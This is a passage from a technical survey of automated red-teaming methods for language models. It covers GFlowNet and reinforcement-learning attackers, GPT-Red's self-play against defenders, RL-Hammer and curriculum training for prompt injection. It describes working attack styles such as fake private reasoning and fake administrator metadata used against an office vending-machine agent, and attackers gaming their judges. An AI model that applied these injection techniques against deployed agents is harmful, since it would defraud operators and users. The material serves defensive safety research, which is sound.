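R(x) = exp(E[log c] / β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

where c is the judge's estimate of the probability that the defender's reply is toxic, E averages over several replies, and π₀(x) is the probability that a reference model would write x. If β = γ = 1 and the judge always gives a clear verdict of 0 or 1, R(x) is f(x)p(x), the top line of the failure distribution, with the reference model supplying p(x).

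The temperatures β and γ strongly affect how often the attacker samples each prompt. If the replies to one prompt score 0.9 and those to another, equally natural prompt score 0.45, the first prompt is sampled twice as often at β = 1 and 1,024 times as often at β = 0.1. An attacker with a low β therefore behaves much like one that maximises reward. Averaging the logarithms of the scores also penalises unreliable attacks. If half the replies to a prompt score 0.99 and half score 0.01, the prompt is treated as if it scored about 0.1 rather than 0.5.

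Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the attacker learns an estimate Z of that total as it trains. The trajectory-balance loss for one prompt is

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

The loss is zero for every prompt only if π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the target. Suppose Z is 4 and a prompt has a reward of 2, so the attacker should write that prompt half the time. If the attacker writes it 10% of the time, the loss is (ln(4 × 0.1 / 2))², or about 2.6, and training raises the probability.

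The loss has the same minimum regardless of where the prompts come from, so Lee and colleagues train on a mixture of stored earlier prompts and new ones that the attacker generates at varying levels of randomness.

They found β and γ hard to set. In one example, three prompts were almost equally toxic, but their log-probabilities under the reference model were −26, −83 and −88. At γ = 1, the attacker should write the most natural prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. A higher γ shrinks this gap but puts less weight on natural language.

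Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every prompt from GFlowNet training that passed thresholds for both toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tuned the original model to imitate those prompts. Each prompt counted equally, however far above the thresholds it was. This stage took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the GFlowNet training.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

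Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, then tried the same prompts on other models. They compared their method with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and with PPO plus the curiosity-driven variety bonuses. They also compared it with a language model that saw five known toxic prompts without further training. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a toxic reply, averaged over five runs.

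| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown examples | 18% | 8% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| PPO with variety bonuses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 15% | 44% |
| GFlowNet and second stage | 85% | 27% | 52% | 68% | 67% |

The attacker trained with REINFORCE wrote nearly the same prompt every time, so its prompts either almost all worked on another model or all failed. The two-stage attacker's success rate against Gemma 2B was 13 points lower, but it wrote prompts that worked on every model.

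However, only the GFlowNet stage samples in proportion to reward, and on its own it did worse than the untrained model on every defender except Mistral. Lee and colleagues suggest that it gets too little reward from safety-tuned defenders to learn. The second stage fixed this by dropping the target distribution and giving equal weight to every prompt that scored well enough. The final attacker therefore samples widely from what the search found, but how often a failure appears in its output is weak evidence of how likely that failure is.

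The zeros for PPO should also be interpreted cautiously. Beutel and colleagues' attacker often succeeded with the same kind of bonus, so the zeros are probably due to the attacker used here or its settings, not to variety bonuses in general.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) reports that GFlowNets are themselves prone to unstable training and mode collapse, and that the noisy rewards of red teaming make the collapse worse. To fix this, the method removes Z by comparing pairs of prompts. When π matches the target distribution, log π(x) − log π(x′) = log R(x) − log R(x′) for any two prompts x and x′, because Z cancels, as it does in DPO.

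### Where the advantage can come from

In theory, a GFlowNet has no advantage over reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward R(x) = π₀(x) exp(s(x)/β), where s(x) is the expected judge score. Sampling in proportion to this reward gives exactly π*, the optimum derived earlier for a KL penalty.

The updates agree too. If the attacker trains on prompts it has just written, the average gradient of the trajectory-balance loss is

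E[∇L] = 2 E[(log π(x) − log R(x)) ∇log π(x)]

because the term with log Z averages to zero. The gradient of the penalised objective J is

∇J = E[(s(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))) ∇log π(x)] = −(β/2) E[∇L]

Lowering L and raising J therefore move the attacker in the same direction. Any practical advantage must come from the choice of β or from training on prompts that the current attacker would rarely write. Such training could matter a lot, because a replay store lets the attacker train repeatedly on the few rare attacks it has found.

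Lee and colleagues' evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Against Llama 2, GFlowNet training collected 9,021 prompts good enough for the second stage, while PPO with variety bonuses collected none. But the two methods differ in their rewards and algorithms as well as in replay. A cleaner experiment would remove replay and the varied randomness from the GFlowNet and keep β fixed.

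### Retraining the defender so that old attacks stop paying

Replay doesn't keep an attacker from returning to easy targets. Yun and colleagues print three prompts from a GFlowNet attacker, and all of them ask how to find out where someone is or lives. Their own method, Active Attacks, makes such prompts unprofitable:

1. The attacker trains against the defender for a fixed number of steps, and a permanent collection keeps the prompts that work.
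2. The defender writes refusals to the collected prompts, under an instruction to refuse, and trains on them.
3. The attacker returns to its original weights and its replay store is emptied, so that it starts afresh against the stronger defender.
4. After the last round, the developer trains the final defender on the prompts from every round.

Yun and colleagues tested this on four defenders of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each defender on one method's attacks, then measured how often it resisted attacks from a range of methods. On average, the defenders resisted 40% of attacks without any safety training, 81% after training on attacks from REINFORCE, 91% after training on those from a GFlowNet, and 99.7% after training on those from Active Attacks. The extra rounds added 6% to the computation.

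Yun and colleagues' headline result, a gain of more than 400 times, is less clear. The Active Attacks attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on GFlowNet attacks, while the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained with Active Attacks. The reported gain is the ratio of these two rates. It shows how one-sided the contest was, but not how much better one attacker is than the other against the same defender. Llama Guard 2 supplied both the training reward and the test results, so any kind of harm it misses is absent from both.

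Tava found that updating the defender only delayed an attacker's collapse, which seems to contradict this result. The difference may be that the attacker here is reset each round, while Tava's kept what it had learned. Each attacker here can collapse onto a few attacks without harm, because the next one starts from scratch against a defender that already resists those attacks, and the pooled rounds provide the variety. This works only if the defender learns to resist a whole kind of attack, whereas KataGo learned to resist only particular rings.

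### Inferring which prompts lead to a behaviour

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start from the behaviour and work backwards. The work comes partly from Transluce, a research laboratory that studies AI behaviour. Its attackers, which it calls investigators, receive a response y and propose prompts x that would produce it. Bayes' rule gives the ideal answer:

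p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how plausible the prompt x is, and p(y | x) is how likely the defender is to respond to it with y. Sampling from this distribution, the posterior, would show which plausible prompts lead to the behaviour and in what proportions.

Generating a response from a prompt is easy, so Li and colleagues first collect a million prompt-response pairs and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. They then use DPO to favour prompts that make the response more likely. After DPO, the investigator tends to collapse onto a narrow set of prompts, often ones that ask the defender to repeat the desired text.

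To get past the collapse, they train a series of investigators, each with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log p̄(x | y)

where p̄ is the average of the investigators so far. A prompt that earlier investigators would often write has a high p̄, so it now earns less. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for improving a solution by repeatedly mixing in new parts. As in Active Attacks, the variety comes from pooling attackers that may each be narrow, but here the penalty changes the attacker's reward and leaves the defender alone.

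The DPO investigator succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 98% of 50 harmful requests, with 25 attempts at each. The next three investigators succeeded on 88%, 80% and 86%, and the pooled set matched the 98% with much higher entropy. Pooling three investigators also raised the success rate for making the model state common misconceptions from about 85% to 93%, but it meant 75 attempts per misconception instead of 25, so some of that gain would have come from the extra attempts alone.

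The investigators don't aim at the true posterior, either. Li and colleagues maximise

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ H + β₂ E[log p(x)]

where H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts. The best solution is proportional to p(y | x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁), which is the posterior only if both weights are 1. In their main test of the method, the weights were 0.6 and 0.1, so plausibility enters to the power of one sixth. If one prompt is a million times less plausible than another and works equally well, the investigator should write it only ten times less often. That is a reasonable choice for discovering strategies, but it makes the output a poor guide to what ordinary users will meet.

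Even the exact posterior would be only as realistic as the prior, p(x). Li and colleagues use a language model for p(x), and the prompts it assigns high probability may differ from what users type. The problem is worse for malicious users, because they choose prompts for their effect, and a successful prompt can quickly become common.

### How close do samplers get?

Most of these studies don't compare the attacker's output with the true distribution of failures, because nobody knows it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a setting where it is known. They sampled 50 million short replies to each of 20 ordinary prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and used a program to search the billion replies for simple behaviours, such as swearing or an unexpected Chinese character. The resulting 21 tasks involve behaviours that occur in anywhere from one in ten replies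 to one in 100,000.

These failures occur in replies to a fixed prompt rather than in attacks, but the sampler faces the same problem of producing rare texts more often without distorting their proportions. Xun and colleagues score each sampler by the KL divergence, in both directions, between its distribution and the true distribution of failures. The forward divergence is high if the sampler misses common failures, and the reverse divergence is high if it produces failures that the model itself would almost never produce.

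On one swearing task, they got these results:

| Sampler | Model runs needed to build it | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on true failures | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best of many system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering the model's activations | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

A forward divergence of 25 means the sampler makes a typical true failure about e²⁵ (70 billion) times less likely than it should be. Over all 21 tasks, the lower-compute methods stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on true failures caught up with them after about a million runs, but it requires first finding those failures by brute force, which is the computation a sampler is supposed to avoid.

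GFlowNet training and four other methods from earlier work were no more efficient than this plain fine-tuning. The GFlowNet had a slightly lower reverse divergence at its largest budget, but the difference was within one standard error. The trained samplers did worst on the rarest behaviours, where they found few examples to learn from.

The benchmark may be harder for GFlowNets than red teaming is, because the sampler learns only whether a reply shows the behaviour. Lee and colleagues' attacker learned from a graded toxicity score, which can reward near misses. All-or-nothing attacks, such as prompt injections, give no reward for near misses.

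An easy improvement was to choose at random among up to 16 good system prompts, picking better prompts more often. This covered more of the true failures than always using the best prompt, and was no less realistic.

### Keeping the best attack of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) gives up on proportions and aims for one strong attack of every kind. It divides attacks into a grid, with a risk category such as fraud or violence along one side and an attack style such as role-play along the other. The method adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm whose pseudocode *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out. One step goes like this:

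1. Pick a stored attack and a cell for the new attack.
2. Have a language model rewrite the stored attack to fit the risk and style of that cell.
3. Send the result to the defender, and have a judge assess the reply.
4. Store the new attack if the cell is empty or if it works better than the attack already there.

A strong attack in one cell can't replace a weaker one in another, so the archive can't collapse onto a single cell. Good attacks also help fill other cells. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that a prompt that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another. For the simulated car, a grid with a cell for each kind of crash would return one crash of each kind. This is more informative than the most likely failure alone, but it doesn't reveal that 83% of crashes involve the cyclist.

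Rainbow Teaming produces an archive, not a trained attacker. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train attackers on the same principle. They tell the attacker which risk and style to aim for, organise its replay store by these categories, and train several specialised attackers instead of one. Once trained, such attackers can write new attacks for a given risk and style without repeating the search.

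A grid fixed in advance leaves out any strategy its designer didn't list. It also hides variety within a cell. If two unrelated role-play attacks both lead to fraud, the archive keeps only the stronger one. A developer who fixes the weakness it exploits may not learn about the other attack until a later search.

Attacks that combine strategies fit poorly too. Damianakis and Psounis search a published list of 34 prompt-injection techniques, divided into 132 narrower ones, trying one narrower technique at a time. But a typical hand-collected injection combines three of the 34 techniques. A grid of every combination of up to three techniques would need 6,579 cells and would still have no cell for a technique that nobody has named.

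## Does facing many defenders keep an attacker varied?

Facing many defenders can keep an attacker varied only if the defenders have different weaknesses and the attacker can find out which defender it faces. Even then, the attacker gains from switching attacks between defenders, but not from finding several ways to beat the same one. In the largest published experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red in 2026. OpenAI reports that many defenders prevented mode collapse, but it has published no measurement of the attacker's variety.

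### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained alongside a group of defenders. Wallace and colleagues describe each iteration in seven steps:

1. Sample a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the group.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually the result of a tool call, and what it should achieve, such as deleting files. The attacker also receives some context, such as the user's latest message.
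3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender until it submits a final attack. The test runs are then discarded.
4. Check that the final attack is valid, and give it a reward of 0 if it isn't.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Compute a reward for each side.
7. Update the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning.

The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric, because the defender must also finish the user's task.

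Step 3 lets the attacker learn about the defender it faces, because after each draft it can see feedback from judge models and what the defender did, often with the probabilities the defender gave to its tokens. Wallace and colleagues tested this set-up on an attacker with no special training and found that revising drafts succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

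The whole run is the largest published safety run of its kind, similar in scale to a production model's reinforcement learning. It also included ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would keep its general abilities.

### Why many defenders might help

In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues ran self-play with a single defender, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. They found that including many defenders, especially ones highly robust to different types of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses.

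A small example shows when this should work. Suppose there are three defenders and four attacks, with these success rates:

| Attack | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Specialised against A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Specialised against B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 37% |
| Specialised against C | 10% | 10% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart does best by always using the general attack, because only its average success rate matters. It collapses to one attack, just as it would against a single defender. If it can tell them apart, it does best by using all three specialised attacks, which raises its success rate from 60% to 90%. Like the detailed prompts in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment, the defender's replies to early drafts give the attacker different situations, each with its own best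 attack.

If the general attack worked 95% of the time on every defender, training wouldn't push the attacker to specialise. This is probably why it helps to include defenders that resist different attacks. Adding more defenders with the same weakness wouldn't change which attack is best.

The published evidence for specialisation comes from an early GPT-Red run against nine frozen defenders. After training, Wallace and colleagues tested the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. Successful attacks didn't always transfer, so the researchers concluded that the attacker had found diverse strategies specific to different models. Because the defenders were frozen, their adaptation can't explain the result.

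But the test doesn't measure how different the attacks were. An attack could fail to transfer because it uses another strategy, or because it uses the same strategy with details that suit one defender. Some attacks may also fail on a second try by chance, even against the defender they first beat. Wallace and colleagues don't report the same test for an attacker trained against one defender, which would have been a useful comparison.

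A smaller example also suggests that the defender influences the style of attack. *Heads of Security* (2026) prints attacks that pursue the same two goals, written by attackers trained against two different injection defences. Attacks on one defence are long and keep restating the request, while attacks on the other are shorter and claim that the agent already has permission. The shorter attacks failed, so they may show only where training had led the attacker, not a weakness in that defence.

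### What GPT-Red achieved

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the 2025 competition scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. None of the scenarios were part of its training. Some of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues also caution that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

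GPT-Red also worked outside benchmarks. In OpenAI's office, an AI agent runs a vending machine and takes messages from customers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

None of these results measures variety, since an attacker could succeed in every scenario with one strategy. Wallace and colleagues inspected the attacks and report strong diversity, even among attempts in the same scenario. They print eight randomly chosen examples. At least three imitate the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistakes planted instructions for its own thoughts. Others imitate a notice from a testing tool or an error message from a software project. The examples vary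 somewhat, but fake reasoning is common among them. Wallace and colleagues say it reliably works against a wide range of models, which makes it close to the general attack in the example above.

GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks and held GPT-Red's success rate below 4%. It also resisted 95.9% of attacks that used fake reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On other held-out attacks and scenarios, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

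### Does one changing defender do the same job?

A defender that learns during training also gives the attacker a series of different opponents. In controlled runs with one attacker and one smaller GPT-5 model, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist the current attack strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker used simple attacks first and more complex ones later.

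A run like this can produce many kinds of attack over time, even if the attacker uses only a few at any moment. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so they hadn't just adapted to the latest defender. But they may have dropped their earlier strategies, because a single stronger strategy could beat the older defenders too. A developer who wants variety should save attacks from the whole run.

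Liu and colleagues provide the best measurements suggesting that a changing defender keeps an attacker varied. They compared Self-RedTeam's attacker, which trains alongside its defender, with one trained against a fixed defender. They embedded attacks on a held-out set of requests, measured the similarity between pairs, and found that the co-trained attacker's attacks were 17.8% more varied.

Most of this difference seems to come from the attacker with the fixed defender losing variety. In a separate comparison using an abliterated Llama, the untrained attacker had a diversity score of 0.832 and the co-trained one 0.866, only 4% higher. If the two comparisons are on the same scale, the attacker with the fixed defender would have scored about 0.74, well below the untrained model. Co-training would then have mainly preserved existing variety.

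Embedding distances also mix changes of subject with changes of technique. The attacker with the fixed defender kept returning to a few subjects, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the original request was about something else. Only about 60% of its rewrites kept the original request's label of harmful or benign. To measure technique more directly, Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from each attacker, written from the same requests near the end of training. GPT-4o then identified the main strategy in each attack from 35 published strategies.

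| | Fixed defender | Co-trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common strategy | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy of the strategies, H (bits) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of strategies, 2^H | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The effective number is how many equally common strategies would have the same entropy. The co-trained attacker mostly used three strategies: toning down the request, placing it in a detailed context, and implying the harm without stating it. Each appeared in 24% to 30% of its attacks. This is stronger evidence of variety than the embeddings. The gap was smaller for benign requests, where the effective numbers were 3.3 and 4.9.

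However, the co-trained attacker's success rate fell as its defender improved, while the other attacker kept succeeding against a defender that never changed. An attacker that earns less reward may narrow less because it has less to reinforce. A fairer test would compare the two attackers at similar levels of success, as Tava did with frozen and co-trained defenders. Private reasoning also seems to matter, since a co-trained attacker that wrote its attacks without it was the least varied of all those compared. A changing defender therefore isn't enough by itself to keep an attacker varied.

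Other experiments also count against relying on one changing defender. In Tava's runs, a changing defender only delayed the narrowing, and Tava notes that Bullwinkel and colleagues also reported a loss of variety during co-training. GPT-Red's preliminary runs had the same problem. Self-RedTeam updates its defender at every step, whereas Tava's defender learned much less often, which may partly explain why their results differ. The two systems also have different rewards, and Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender share weights, so these experiments can't isolate the cause.

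### Pooling rewards from easy and hard defenders

Researchers also use several defenders to give an attacker some early successes when the defender they care about resists nearly every attack.

RL-Hammer does this by trying each attack on two defenders at once. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, give the attacker a reward of 1 if it beats both, α if it beats only the robust one, 1 − α if it beats only the easy one, and 0 if it beats neither. The four cases amount to a weighted sum:

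r = α x_robust + (1 − α) x_easy

Here each x is 1 if the attack beats that defender and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0.5, the reward is the fraction of defenders beaten.

Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks. Four beat only the easy defender, one beats both the easy and the robust defender, and three beat neither. With α = 0.5, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The attack that beat both has an advantage of +1.89, those that beat only the easy defender have +0.38, and the failures have −1.13. If no attack had beaten the robust defender, the attacker could still have learned from the difference between beating the easy one and beating neither.

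Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, without a KL penalty, and used another copy of the same model as the easy defender. An attacker trained only on the easy defender failed against GPT-4o on all 100 injection tasks in the test set. Training on both the easy defender and GPT-4o raised its success rate against GPT-4o to 98%. To attack GPT-5, they also included GPT-5-mini in training, and the attacker's success rate against GPT-5 was 72%.

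These attackers often converged on one universal strategy, even though they faced two or three defenders. In one run, the attacker added the same kind of polite opening and closing to every request. Wen and colleagues point out that a fixed template could have replaced the model. In other runs, the attacker found different templates, including one with a commanding tone.

RL-Hammer and GPT-Red can lead to opposite results because they reward attacks differently. RL-Hammer scores each attack on all its defenders, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the attack's success rates. The best response is the attack with the highest average, which is the general attack in the earlier table. GPT-Red's final attack faces only one defender, which the attacker has already been able to test. The number of defenders matters less than whether each attack faces all of them or just one.

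RL-Hammer's attacker trained on GPT-5-mini with the easy defender succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-5-mini, but 0% against GPT-5 and 4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks that follow a template can therefore still be specific to one model. GPT-Red's attacker could have passed the nine-defender test with nine templates, one for each defender.

### Training on harder and harder defenders

Pooling stops working when the gap between the defenders is too wide. In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), RL-Hammer failed on every attempt against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two recent OpenAI models. The paper instead trains one attacker on a sequence of increasingly robust defenders, starting each stage with the attacker from the previous stage.

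The paper measures how much an attacker can learn from a defender by the probability that a group of K attacks contains both a success and a failure. If each attack on a task succeeds with probability s, this is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

averaged over the tasks. With 16 attacks per group, the probability is about 1.6% if s is 0.1%, and 56% if s is 5%. The exact value doesn't have to be high at the start, but it can't be close to zero. Before each stage, the method therefore freezes the current attacker and picks the most robust available defender that it can still sometimes beat.

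The attacker was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each stage used PISmith, Yin and colleagues' method for training an attacker when successes are rare. The attacker trained on the software-project tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and was tested on all 560 AgentDyn cases, which also include shopping and everyday tasks. The table lists ASR@1 followed by ASR@10.

| Training | Against GPT-5.6-Luna | Against GPT-5.6-Terra |
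|---|---|---|
| Final defender only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Rewards pooled with an easy defender (RL-Hammer) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then the final defender | 0.4% / 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then the final defender | 66.3% / 87.5% | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

Training on GPT-5-nano prepared the attacker for Luna, but training on GPT-4o-mini didn't. (One sentence in the paper says GPT-5-nano was the defender that didn't help, but the results show it was GPT-4o-mini.) For Terra, the attacker needed to train on Luna first. Before any training on Terra, an attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against it. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, with at least one success on 6.1% of the tasks. That was enough for training on Terra to reach an ASR@10 of 45%.

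The final attacker also worked against six models it had never trained on, with ASR@10s from 22% on Gemini-3.6-flash to 95% on DeepSeek-v4-flash. This is useful to a developer who wants to reuse the attacker, but it suggests one general strategy more than a collection of specialised ones. The paper prints an attack from each stage for only one case. In that case, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to abandon the user's task, while the one trained on GPT-5-nano presents the malicious action as a required first step of that task. The next two attackers do the same in plainer words. The training sequence evidently led to a better strategy, but the paper doesn't measure whether the attacker used several.

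These results are also evidence about how much GPT-Red missed. A far smaller attacker found many attacks that worked on Luna and Terra, two models in the GPT-5.6 family. However, both are less robust than GPT-5.6-Sol and may not have received the same training. The final attacker never trained against Sol, and its attacks on Sol had an ASR@1 of 2.9% and an ASR@10 of 7.3%.

### How much of a diversity reward this replaces

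Using varied defenders has an advantage over a diversity reward because the attacker earns nothing for any change, such as switching the case of letters or adding padding, unless the change helps it beat a defender. Nobody has to define in advance what counts as a new strategy, either.

The disadvantage of relying on many defenders is that developers usually want to know all the ways one particular model fails. However many defenders the attacker has trained on, a reward for success alone gives it no incentive to use a second strategy on the same defender and intent once the first works well. A diversity reward provides that incentive. Training on several defenders can replace it only to the extent that the developer's model shares their different weaknesses.

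A developer could get closer to this by using copies of that one model as the defenders, each trained to resist a different known kind of attack. The attacker would have to look for other weaknesses in each copy, much as it does in Active Attacks when the defender learns to resist the attacks from earlier rounds. This would work only if the copies resisted whole kinds of attack and the weaknesses found in them also existed in the original.

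The evidence so far supports using varied defenders alongside a diversity reward, but not as a replacement for it. Wallace and colleagues haven't published a diversity score for GPT-Red or compared GPT-Red with an attacker trained on a diversity reward. A direct test would train attackers with equal computation against one defender, against one defender with a diversity reward, and against many defenders. It would then give each attacker the same intents and count how many different strategies succeed against a model that none of them had trained against.

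## How is an attacker kept to valid and realistic attacks?

Developers keep attacks valid by withholding reward from attacks that break stated rules and by limiting which text the attacker can change. They keep attacks realistic by favouring text that resembles what people write. Realism is harder to achieve because the right standard depends on who is likely to attack the defender.

### Four faults

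An attack can count as a success and still reveal nothing useful. Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot to keep a cake recipe secret, and the attacker tries to get it.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The attack drops its intent | The attacker asks for an ordinary sponge recipe, and the chatbot gives one |
| The attack fools the judge instead of the defender | The chatbot invents a recipe, and the judge mistakes it for the secret one |
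| The attack uses powers the assumed adversary lacks | The attacker is supposed to write a customer's message, but it rewrites the bakery's instructions so that the recipe is no longer secret |
| The attack is text nobody would write | A string of unrelated words and symbols happens to make the chatbot reveal the recipe |

The ordinary recipe and the invented one do not reveal the secret recipe. Rewriting the instructions does reveal it, but no customer could do that. The string of symbols is a harder case because a customer could send it, but hardly any would think to.

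### Keeping to the intent

Attackers drop their intent because an easier request succeeds more often. Liu and colleagues' attacker often did so against a fixed defender.

AdvGame (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*) is especially vulnerable to invalid attacks on benign requests, where the attacker earns reward if the defender deflects. The easiest way to earn it would be to turn the request into a harmful one, which the defender should deflect. AdvGame's rule that a faithful attack always beats an unfaithful one is meant to prevent this.

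GPT-Red gives invalid attacks a reward of 0, while AdvGame gives unfaithful attacks a lower reward than faithful ones that fail. The difference matters most early in training. Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks, five of them unfaithful, and the defender resists all eight. If failures and invalid attacks both earn 0, all eight rewards are the same and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Under AdvGame's rule, the three faithful attacks earn more than the five unfaithful ones, so the attacker can learn to keep its intent before it learns to succeed.

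AdvGRPO uses a softer penalty. An unfaithful attack loses the prompt reward, P, but can still earn the attack reward, A, which has twice the weight. Most off-topic attacks lose A too, because the defender's answer doesn't match the original goal.

### Attacks that contain their own answer

An attacker can also put the harmful content in its own prompt, leaving the defender little to add. In the bakery example, it might write out a recipe and ask the chatbot to translate it into French. The reply would contain a recipe, but the chatbot would have revealed nothing.

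Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attackers, when trained on multi-turn conversations, often answered the harmful request themselves. A program now checks for signs of this, such as code blocks, headings and numbered lists, and sets P to 0 if it finds them. The check takes little compute, but it would miss an answer in plain prose and could penalise a genuine attack that includes a list.

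Setting P to 0 doesn't always stop training from favouring such an attack. Suppose one attack in a group of eight answers the request itself and has A = 0.9 and P = 0, while the other seven have A = 0.1 and P = 0.8. After AdvGRPO standardises each reward within the group, this attack scores +2.65 on A and −2.65 on P. P has half the weight of A, so the total is 2.65 − 1.32, or about +1.32, and training therefore makes the attack more likely.

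GPT-Red (Wallace et al.) is stricter. It rejects any jailbreak that already contains disallowed content and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply gives the user nothing materially new. In the example above, a rejection would remove the reward for A as well.

### Fooling the judge

With enough attempts, an attacker will find the judge's mistakes by chance. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, an attack that collects 10,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Training makes this worse because it rewards each false success, which makes similar attacks more likely.

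*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on more than 6,000 replies from four open models. The judges did only slightly better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judge JailJudge scored a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The rate was lowest for GCG-REINFORCE, which most resembles a trained attacker because it uses a judge's scores to improve its attacks.

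Correcting for these errors can reverse a ranking. Best-of-N, which randomly changes characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions, had the highest success rate in one comparison. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its apparent successes that people had confirmed, best-of-N ranked last.

The paper's title makes judges sound worse in general than the result shows, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals that judges handle easily. But an attacker in training learns mainly from replies that a judge has flagged, so the judges' poor performance on this set still matters here. The labellers also applied a lenient standard, counting a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong. The invented cake recipe would therefore have counted as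 harmful.

Adding judges isn't a reliable remedy, because on some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Collecting several apparent successes for each goal helps more. If half of an attack's apparent successes are real and the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five is real.

Scores that don't come from a language model can also mislead. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker trained against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, earned reward when the defender became more likely to produce a target string. The attacker could choose both the target string and the text around it, and it soon learned to repeat one string many times so that the defender would echo it. The researchers advise matching the score closely to real success and reading the attacks during training.

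People can also correct the judge's mistakes. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched for unexpected behaviour, but their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin. They replaced its vague criteria with a series of yes-or-no questions. A person then labelled examples that the search had found, and a language model revised the questions wherever the judge disagreed with the person. They repeated this until the two sets of labels consistently matched. Because the examples came from the search, each round tested the judge on the kind of mistake the search was exploiting.

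### Limiting what the attacker can change

The simplest way to keep an attacker from using unrealistic powers is to never give it those powers. In GPT-Red's injection scenarios, the attacker can change one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, such as downloaded market reports. It can't change the user's standing instructions to the agent or the way the search tool works. The training system inserts the attack at a place chosen in advance, such as the body of an email or a banner advertisement, so the attacker can't edit anything else.

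Programs and language models check other rules after the attack is written. An attack may have to fit the format a tool normally returns, or stay below a length limit. If the attacker replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts the defender needs for the user's task. An attack that fails a check earns 0. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and consider the checks highly effective, but they publish no error rate.

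An attacker can still lie within these limits. GPT-Red beat the office vending machine by adding fake metadata that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. This attack is valid because a customer could type the same thing, but changing the machine's real list of administrators would not be.

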